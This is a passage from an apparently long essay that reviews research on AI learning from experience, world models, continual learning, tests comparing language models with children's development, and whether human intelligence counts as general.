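The program shows that human examples can be unnecessary, but under conditions that few other tasks meet. It had the exact rules, so it could look ahead without error, and it could play unlimited games at no risk. Sutton accepts this. He told Sequoia that people already know the model in games and formal mathematics, and that the hard case is an agent that must first learn its model. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. When Patel raised this as a limit on reinforcement learning, Sutton replied that the aim was never to have one agent for all the games. He sees chess and an Atari game as just different situations in a single life.

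### Designs for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) sets out the larger programme. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, it divides recent AI into three eras: simulation, with AlphaGo; human data, from GPT-3 on; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Future agents would learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. They would act in the world as well as talk, and their rewards would come from measured results. A fitness coach, for example, would learn from its client's heart rate and sleep, whereas today a person judges in advance whether the advice sounds good.

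AlphaProof is an odd choice as an early example of this era, because it learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people before it generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It is better evidence for learning from experience on top of human data than for learning from experience alone.

Sutton's own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), starts from an agent with four parts. A policy picks an action for each situation. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead, so that a chess player who captures a piece can learn from the improved prospects before the game ends. A perception component turns raw signals into a description of the current situation. A transition model predicts the results of each action.

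OaK adds a way for the agent to set its own problems. Sutton illustrated it at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again. With that example, the five steps listed by MIT CSAIL, the university's AI laboratory, go roughly like this:

1. The agent creates a feature, a signal that describes something about its situation, such as "the rattle is sounding".
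2. It sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns a solution, which Sutton calls an option. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, in this case grasping and shaking until the sound comes.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what the situation will be when the option ends and how much reward will come along the way.
5. It plans with these models, and can treat each option as if it were a single move.

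The agent then builds new features out of old ones, so later problems can be more abstract. A plan to fly to another city would consist of long options, each built from shorter ones, down to the movement of a hand. The agent runs all the steps of this learning process at once. According to galtay, a blogger who heard Sutton present OaK in 2025, the agent also ranks its features, sets problems only for the best ones and tracks how useful everything has been.

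Drescher's schema mechanism had a similar loop, in which reliable chains of actions became new actions. But his program needed about 140 ready-made signals, whereas OaK is supposed to contain nothing specific to any world. Sutton thinks the core could be about five pages of code. He admits that he can't show a large example, because OaK needs a reliable way to learn continually, which researchers don't have yet. They also need a method for generating good new features. *LIFE* (2026), a proposal for energy-efficient learning agents, found only components of OaK scattered across several code collections.

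### Why the learning should never stop

Sutton bases his case for lifelong learning on the "big world" hypothesis, which he developed with his former student Khurram Javed. According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents just as complex. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on the agent's situation. For example, someone who starts a new job has to learn what their particular clients like, which no training could have covered in advance.

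*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) states the idea mathematically by treating the agent as a program running inside a larger computer. However big the program is, it can't represent everything around it, so it can always benefit from further learning.

An obvious reply is that engineers can simulate much of the world. Sequoia's Sonya Huang noted that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that people had to build the simulator and repeatedly find and fix the places where it differed from real roads. He wants an agent that builds and repairs its own simulator. This is a fair point about how much labour simulation takes, though he also concedes that the cars can drive. The hypothesis itself is hard to deny. It implies that an agent must keep taking in new information, but not that the information has to go into the weights, and much of the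 dispute about language models is over whether it does.

### LeCun's world model

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025, takes a different lesson from animals, because he thinks their young learn mostly by watching. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision alone. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Critics object that most of this visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that a learner needs such regularity, because it can't predict anything from data without it.

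His design, from a 2022 position paper, centres on a world model. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts how a proposed series of actions would change it. A cost module rates the predicted result, partly by fixed drives that the designers build in. The agent simulates many series of actions and carries out the one with the lowest cost. It uses trial and error in the real world only as a last resort, which makes the design very different from Sutton's.

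LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is most distinctive in what it predicts. It turns the present scene and a later scene into short lists of numbers, called representations, and learns to predict the later list from the earlier one. A program that had to predict every pixel of a video would use most of its computation on details such as the movement of leaves, but JEPA's representations can leave out whatever is unpredictable. If the network turns every scene into the same list, however, its predictions are always right but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by also training the network to keep its representations varied. AgentWiki credits LeCun's team with the first JEPA system that learns from raw pixels, with all its parts trained together, without collapsing: LeWorldModel, from March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models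 Bet* (2026), preprints by researchers around him that May gave a proof in support of the JEPA approach but also showed that current models are still brittle.

### Three companies in late 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, and IBM lists NVIDIA and Toyota's venture fund among the company's backers. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still telling audiences in July 2026 that language models are a dead end.

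Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised even more. Its 1.1 billion dollar round in April 2026 was the largest first funding round in European history and valued the company at 5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the chips for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best humans (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, because a system that starts with random play in such a large game learns almost nothing. A system that learns only by reinforcement would have to solve that problem in a much larger world.

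Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed started in July 2026, is deliberately much smaller. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes its long-term goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with present technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He and Sutton expect hardware to become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so a system that ran on 2,000 watts today would be on track to meet the goal. They think the right algorithm could do this, but they have not demonstrated one.

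Javed warns that results on the new path will get worse before they get better, and says that the big laboratories can't take it because they have products to sell. An early drop in results would explain why the companies on this path have little to show so far, but so would a mistaken approach.

### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered Sutton in October 2025. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that today's leading models don't cleanly demonstrate the Bitter Lesson because people shape them at every stage, from choosing the text to designing the rewards. But Karpathy rejects the two usual proofs that a machine could do without human shaping, as TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarizes. AlphaZero did learn from scratch, but only in a closed game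 with fixed rules, and animals, which learn in the open world, don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra is running within minutes, whereas if its brain began with random connections, as a neural network does, it would only twitch.

Karpathy therefore compares pretraining with evolution. Nobody can rerun hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, but training a network to predict internet text is a practical way to start it somewhere better than random. He calls this "our crappy evolution". He says the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, an imperfect copy of what people have written.

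In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy expects animal minds and language models to stay different because different pressures shape them. Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive among rivals and relatives, which gave them fear, curiosity and strong social skills. Language models are shaped by imitating text, by rewards for solving set problems, and by users' preferences, which favour flattery. An animal that fails badly at any one important task may die, so animals become competent all round. A model that can't count the letters in a word faces no such threat, which in his view is why its abilities are so uneven. If Karpathy is right, the path claim wrongly assumes that animal intelligence, the only example we have, is the only kind possible.

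### What fits in a genome

Sutton and Karpathy both appeal to animals, so it matters how much an animal is born with. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out an upper limit on this in *A critique of pure learning* (2019).

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and at a modest thousand connections each that makes 10¹⁴ connections, or synapses. To say where one synapse leads, a list would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, and that takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. The full list would need:

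10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, not counting the strength of each connection. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so listing its wiring takes only about 58,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

The human genome must therefore contain rules that generate wiring, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Such rules are short but can produce a great deal of structure, as the zebra shows. Zador and three colleagues later tried the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained networks on standard tasks, then compressed the weights by several orders of magnitude into a set of rules. Networks rebuilt from these rules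 could perform nearly as well as the originals before any new training. When the original tasks were more complex, the rebuilt networks also adapted better to new tasks.

The arithmetic alone doesn't settle how much of an adult's ability is inborn, because either repeated rules or later learning could supply the missing detail. Zador's view that much of this ability is innate relies on what newborn animals can do. His figures do weaken the claim that animals prove learning from scratch works. Sutton's answer is that every child has to start again, but engineers could copy a machine that has already learned.

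The figures also complicate Karpathy's comparison. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, more than 2,500 times the size of the genome. Evolution passes on compact instructions for building a learner, while pretraining also supplies a large store of ready-made knowledge. Karpathy sees this as a defect. He told Patel in October 2025 that the knowledge may be holding the networks back, and that he would like to remove much of what they have memorized while keeping their ability to reason. None of this shows that a machine needs anything like a genome. The bottleneck comes from how animals reproduce, and a computer program can pass on all of its weights.

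### Can a language model keep learning?

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia that he takes animals as an inspiration, not a constraint, and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining. Both object to keeping the weights fixed once people start using the model.

Two problems have kept engineers from simply letting networks train continuously. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network learned earlier. The other is loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually gets worse at learning anything. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent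 on the two-thousandth, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

Their remedy, continual backprop, keeps resetting a few little-used units to new random weights, so that the network always has fresh units to learn with. To prevent forgetting, Sutton would also give every weight its own learning speed and have the network learn those speeds. Most weights would then barely change with each new example. He calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to combine the two methods within a couple of years.

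Builders of language models have mostly worked around the problem. *Agents in the Large* (2026), a design for agents that run continuously, divides earlier work into methods that put new knowledge into the model's parameters and methods that keep it in external stores the model can consult. A model can also be given recent events in its context, the text it is processing. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested 14 models this way, using growing texts in which the facts keep changing. It did not update the models' parameters, and it names learning in the parameters as future work. Sutton would say that such a model reads without learning. For a user, the difference matters only if written information isn't enough, for example when a job requires a skill that no written description can convey.

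Some companies do change the weights. Javed's example is Cursor, which makes programming tools and updates its models based on how people use them. He accepts this as continual learning. The method needs a large batch of data from many people, because an update from a single example would damage the rest of the model. One user therefore can't use it to teach a personal copy something specific. Language models can already keep learning from many users, but learning from one stream of experience, as every animal does, is still unsolved.

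Sutton told Sequoia that nobody in the field has an agent that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be counterexamples. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes a small system, outside language, that learns and plans this way. Its agent keeps running totals that summarize all its past data and uses them to calculate the best overall model at any moment, so new data don't overwrite old. The calculation works because the agent's features are fixed in advance and only the weights on them change, so it doesn't contradict Javed's narrower claim that no such system discovers its own abstractions.

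If an OaK agent worked at scale, it would show that animal-style learning is sufficient for general intelligence. Showing that it is necessary would require models with frozen weights and good notes to keep failing at work that people learn over months, even as they improve at everything else. Javed doesn't think his methods would work on an existing model, because the learning speeds of its weights have to develop along with its knowledge, but he thinks they would work on a new foundation model that used them from the start of training.

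## Have language models acquired abilities in the order that children do?

Under the path claim, a general intelligence must acquire its abilities in the order that children do, so a machine that does adult work well should already have the abilities of a toddler. Researchers could not test this for decades because no program did enough different things to compare with a child. Language models do, and researchers have compared them with children while the models train, when they train on only as many words as a child hears, and after training, using the tests that psychologists give to children.

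### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at draughts or on an intelligence test, but could hardly give them the sight and movement of a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people judge how hard a task is by how much effort they feel. A chess problem takes conscious effort, while picking up a cup takes almost none, even though the brain does a great deal of work to control the movement.

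Like Rodney Brooks, Moravec explained this by how long each ability had been evolving. But Brooks advised engineers to begin with the oldest abilities, seeing and moving, whereas the paradox implies that machines will get adult reasoning first and a toddler's skills last, roughly the reverse of a child's order. The paradox doesn't concern the order in which a learner picks up the parts of a single ability, such as grammar, so models and children could still learn the parts of language in the same order.

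### What a model learns first

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared the order in which children and language models learn grammar. Their data on children came from an earlier study by Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who recorded 54 Hebrew speakers between 18 months and nearly six years old talking at home. The study collected about 150 utterances per child on average and counted a construction as learned if the child used it at all. Children begin with simple sentences ("The boy sang"), then produce questions ("What sound does a cow make?"), and later put one clause inside another ("The boy that I saw sang").

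Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from Wikipedia. The copies differed only in a random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the text. Every 100 training steps, each copy took 96 tests called probes. A probe is a long list of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boys sing" and "The boys sings". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

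The copies learned the probes in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order). Only three probes had a counterpart in the children's data, and all three tested subject-verb agreement, in simple sentences, in questions, and across a relative clause. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these in the children's order. Three items can come in six orders, so about eight models would match by chance.

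That number depends on what counts as learning. In the comparison with children, the paper counted a model as having learned a probe once its accuracy passed 55 per cent. The paper also ranks all the probes by how long a model takes to reach 90 per cent of its own final accuracy. By that measure, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things the models learned, and a much harder kind of question was among the first. Evanson and colleagues doubt this second measure, because a model that never gets good at a probe needs little progress to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy.

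The models may also have been using a shortcut, matching the verb to the nearest noun. This gives the right answer in "The cat of the lady is hungry" but the wrong one in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". On sentences of the second type, the 48 models never beat chance for relative clauses and barely reached it for questions, so they had hardly learned the later constructions. A larger GPT-2, trained on about 200 times as much text, scored above 75 per cent.

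The most useful evidence on the path claim is that about 95 per cent of the probes began to improve within the first 300 training steps, including those the models took longest to learn. This conflicts with a strict theory of stages, in which a learner must master simple things before starting on complex ones. The models were learning nearly everything at once, at different speeds. Children might do the same, but researchers can't test toddlers often enough to find out.

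Evanson and colleagues suggest that language may have a built-in hierarchy that any learner has to acquire in order. This would lend the path claim a little support, but they also offer a plainer explanation. Simple sentences are much more common than nested ones, and a learner that depends on statistics will pick up common patterns first. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

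Children do not simply learn the most frequent words first. In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared children and language models on more than 600 words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary, and found that the models relied on frequency far more. Concreteness also affected the two very differently, which Chang and Bergen took as a sign of how much children rely on their senses and on other people. *The First 1000 Days* describes a program trained on what individual children heard at home, taken from daily audio and video recordings. The program started with no knowledge of language and discovered units that correspond to the sounds of English. The paper reports that it learned thousands of words along a path close to the individual child's. But the program's designers had based it on ideas about how people learn, so the result does not show that every learner must develop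 like a child.

### Child-sized data, in a child's order

Ordinary language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so if they acquire abilities in a different order, the difference in quantity might be the only reason. Large models are usually trained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes much of this difference by limiting training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. In the first year, 39 per cent of the text was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter, such as speech to children. The organizers raised this share to 70 per cent in the second year, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025).

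The contest still gives models some advantages over children. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model can go through the text ten times and that the contest does not limit computing power. A child hears each conversation only once. Even so, the entries have shown that a neural network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

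Many entrants also tried to copy the order in which children learn. Curriculum learning, which gives a model easy examples before hard ones, was one of the most popular ideas in the first year. The organizers reported that it was largely unsuccessful, though a few teams got modest improvements. By 2025 the strongest systems mostly changed what the model had to predict. The winner of the small track on language tasks, for instance, hid words in the text for the model to guess and changed which words it hid as training went on, a kind of curriculum that was not based on childhood.

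*BabyBabelLM* also describes a German experiment that suggests why easy text might not help. When the researchers varied the mix of sentence types in the training data, models learned words better from fragments, the short phrases that parents often use, but learned syntax better from complex constructions. A curriculum that holds back complex sentences could therefore delay the learning of grammar. However, curriculum training was one of three approaches that stood out among the 18 teams in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). It may still help, but nothing in these results suggests that a model has to start with simple language.

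*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) gives the latest BabyLM round the theme of going beyond English. Models are scored separately on performance and on resemblance to people. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the resemblance score, which compares a model's difficulty with each word to people's reading times and eye movements, and its learning of each word during training to the age at which children learn that word. A team can do well on one score and badly on the other, so resembling a child is evidently not what makes these models good at language.

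Video has proved harder for models to learn from than text. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and two other universities set up the EgoBabyVLM challenge, in which models have to make sense of about a thousand hours of recordings from cameras worn by babies and toddlers. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, current models did worse than expected on this messy footage. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told the press that today's models are good at finding patterns but do not develop common sense or physical reasoning the way a baby does. So far, a child's quantity of data has been enough for models to learn grammar, but not enough for them to learn much of what a child knows by the age of two.

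### Finished models on children's tests

Most people who say that a model has "reached" a certain age are thinking of a test that it took after training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, made the most thorough attempt to apply Piaget's four stages in this way. They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities, from knowing that things still exist out of sight to planning a sequence of actions. Each answer counts as

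(r − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of options. A right answer earns 1. A wrong one costs 1 point if there were two options and a third of a point if there were four, so guessing averages out at zero.

They then gave a sample of the questions to 207 people aged 6 to 20 and kept the 141 questionnaires completed in a reasonable time. Scores rose with age (a correlation of about 0.7), and Wang and colleagues used these results to build a formula that converts a model's scores into an age. The table gives some of their results, multiplied by 100.

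| Test-taker | Hidden things still exist | Deduction | Planning | All questions | Equivalent age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | −4.0 | −0.8 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 52.1 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 54.6 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 64.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 59.4 | 84.7 | 20.0 |
| Human adults | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 21.5 |

At first sight, these results support the path claim. The models' average scores were lower for later stages, as people's were, and newer models scored higher overall. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, performed at the level of a 20-year-old.

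The ages mean little, as the top row shows. OPT, a small model from Meta, scored the equivalent of 24 out of 50 on object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. That is no better than chance. Babies have this understanding, yet the formula gave the model an age of six and a half. The formula gives early abilities little weight, which was hard to avoid because nobody under six took the test. OPT also did better on planning, which belongs to Piaget's last stage, than on object permanence.

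The larger problem is that these questions are asked in words. Wang and colleagues left out reflexes and sensorimotor skills because a text model can't show them, which removed most of the stage that Piaget thought the others depend on. One of the remaining questions is whether a ball on a table is still there after someone covers it with a cloth. An infant shows that she knows this by looking for the ball. A language model can answer correctly just from having read that cloths don't make things vanish, and its training text also contains many descriptions of Piaget's experiments.

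Changing a familiar test so that the usual answer is wrong can reveal borrowed answers. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman did this with a test of whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the standard version, someone finds a bag full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a model can answer the standard version correctly by knowing how such stories usually go.

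#### Tests that words don't help with

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by testing vision. *BabyVision* collects 388 picture puzzles that depend as little as possible on language and knowledge. The tasks include following a tangled line to its end, finding two identical shapes, and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4. Every adult counted the blocks correctly every time, while no model scored above 20.5 per cent on that task.

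Twenty pupils at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a short, 20-puzzle version of the test in one school lesson. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The exact age comparisons are unreliable because the children came from a single school and the test was so short, but the gap is large. Chen and colleagues call the result an "inverted profile of competence" because the same models do well on university-level questions.

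Chen and colleagues think models struggle because they turn a picture into something like a description and then reason about the description. Words record the exact curve of a line poorly, so the model loses track where two lines cross. People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the page, so a test that requires an answer in words may underrate a model. To check this, Chen and colleagues had three image generators draw solutions to 280 of the puzzles. The best scored 18.3 per cent, and none solved any of the mazes. These were different models from the ones that answered in words, so the results don't settle whether answering in words lowers scores, but they give no evidence that it does.

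In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that its small open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7 per cent on BabyVision, and 85.6 per cent when it could write and run code while looking at the picture. The model and the puzzles were the same, so about 20 points depended on the tools it could use. A child who follows a line with a finger is also using an aid, though a less powerful one.

The model's predecessor had scored 28.9 per cent without code. Given the rise to 65.7 in one or two versions, it seems likelier that the model got better at this kind of puzzle, perhaps through training on similar ones, than that models are quickly acquiring an infant's vision. If the model had learned to see better, the other scores Qwen reported should have risen more. Over the same interval, the score on a test of understanding real photographs rose from 84.1 to 85.9, and on a test of the spatial judgement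 that robots need from 62.5 to 65.5.

Models have yet to make such a jump on a newer test of looking at scenes. Humanity's Sixth Sense, released by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian in October 2026, has 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room is really in charge. People got 93.1 per cent, and *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 53.6 per cent, the highest score among 25 models. The testers analysed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94 per cent to things the model had failed to see and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Judging who is in charge is hardly a toddler's skill, so this is not a developmental test, but the results indicate that the weakness BabyVision found is in perception and that better reasoning does not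 fix it.

#### Core knowledge

Children's earliest abilities are what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space that infants show within months of birth. By three or four months, infants expect a hidden object to still exist, long before they will search for it. Psychologists know this because infants look longer at events that should be impossible.

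Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta adapted this method for machines in 2025. They showed models pairs of videos, one of which broke a rule of everyday physics, and checked which was harder for each model to predict. A JEPA model, which had learned only by watching video, reliably picked out the impossible event. Multimodal language models, which handle pictures as well as text, scored much closer to chance. So a machine can have an infant's expectations about objects without any language, or excellent language without those expectations. Children reliably develop the expectations before language, but the comparison gives no sign that either requires the other.

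*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ten tasks covering spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. The tasks adapt all the vision measures in the Baby Toolbox, a set of clinical tests that the US National Institutes of Health recently released. The paper's small model, trained from scratch, did about as well as much larger ones and beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, on some tasks. A model evidently doesn't have to be enormous to acquire the abilities of early childhood, but it may need the right kind of data, which the makers of large models have had little reason to collect.

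### Theorems and laundry

The contrast that Moravec described is now extreme. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, and it has settled other famous open problems. Language models have also become very good at working out unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

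In the same month, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models steered it by writing code, and a separate program kept it balanced. After five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, they repeated the tasks in rooms they had not seen. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine could cross a warehouse without knocking anything over. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall and played a toy piano perfectly. The robot could lift a box only by squeezing it between its palms, because none of the models could make the fingers grasp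 it.

Grasping is among the first things a baby learns, so here the order is very nearly the reverse of a child's.

Part of the failure may be due to the controls rather than the models, since a child doesn't have to write a program to move her hand. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took about 17 minutes. Engineers then changed the software so that Astra could adjust the speed and send several commands at once, and the same model succeeded every time, in about 4 minutes. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) addressed this difficulty by deliberately varying the controls, from direct motor commands to much more general instructions.

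Robots running software designed for movement are also doing much better than robots controlled by language models. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, such as opening a door with a round knob or hanging up a dress shirt and buttoning it. He expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Moravec's paradox still describes well which abilities came first, but it is less reliable for predicting how long the others will take.

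### Did the models skip childhood or borrow it?

Taken at face value, the evidence goes against the path claim. Models could do frontier mathematics before they could trace a line through a maze, and training them in the order children learn helped little or not at all. Two replies are worth considering.

One reply is that a machine that can't load a dishwasher isn't a general intelligence, so it can't be a counterexample. That is a fair use of "general", but it changes the argument. The path claim was meant to be an empirical claim that intelligence can't develop the later abilities without the early ones, but language models did. Someone who still requires the early abilities is making a claim about what a general intelligence should be able to do, which is a version of the target claim.

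The other reply is more serious. The text that language models learn from was written by people who had handled cups and fallen over as children, before they learned to write. On this view, the models haven't shown that childhood is unnecessary, because they rely on what those people learned in theirs. Karpathy's description of models as ghosts fits this view well. So does the pattern of their failures, since mathematicians write down nearly every step of a proof but people rarely write down how hard to grip a plate.

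I think language models did get their knowledge from people, but that doesn't show that they acquired it in the order children do. Text holds what people had learned by the time they wrote, and pretraining mixes nursery rhymes with journal articles, so the model learns from the results of human development without following its sequence. A student can also learn calculus in a year without repeating the centuries of work that produced it, and we still say she has learned it.

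Even if the reply is right, Brooks's defenders can make a weaker claim about whoever first worked out the knowledge. Language models can't be used to test that claim, because all of them were trained on human writing.

Even recent progress with robots has come mostly from copying. Physical Intelligence trains its robots largely on recordings of people operating them by remote control. The robots learn to hang up a shirt from adults who already know how, without first spending months waving their arms about as babies do.

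## Is human intelligence general enough to be the goal?

The target claim makes human ability the goal and measure for AGI, which assumes that human ability is broad enough to be called general. Several researchers disagree, because they think people are specialists who can't see how narrow their own abilities are. Some of them conclude that human level is the wrong goal. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a fairly narrow ability could still be the most useful one to match.

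### People as specialists

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites the public to try it. The AI fails when asked to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and the company explains that most people would fail too. The story illustrates the difference between human-level and general intelligence. Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn, so people are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no person can.

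He lists several tasks that programs could already do in 2020, such as predicting from an image of someone's retina whether they smoke, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time.

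Yampolskiy suggests showing that people could never learn a task by estimating how fast an average person takes in the necessary information. If learning it would take more than 120 years, the task is beyond human learning, even if a computer finishes it in seconds. The test is sensible for a person working alone, but it is less informative about people who can write things down, build instruments or divide the work, and people built all the programs on his list.

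He defines AGI as a machine that can learn whatever any agent can learn. Such a machine would surpass people in almost every area, so he concludes, from the definition alone, that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. This leaves no word for what many people mean by AGI, a machine about as versatile as a person.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) use chess to reach a similar view of people in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. In their view, people similarly overestimate their abilities in general because they judge themselves on tasks that evolution equipped them for.

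The example is good evidence that a human champion is a poor measure of how well chess can be played. It is weaker evidence that human intelligence is narrow, because Carlsen's brain was not made for chess, yet he learned to play it extremely well by any standard that existed before computers.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The same disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he explained that people nevertheless feel general because they can consider only the problems they can imagine, and they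 are general across those.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's term for the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. By "general" he meant that a system's design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and today's large AI models come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

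Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, a real person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

Those who deny that the Turing machine standard shows human intelligence to be general have the better argument. A person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, but an old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Too many machines meet the standard for it to explain what is special about people.

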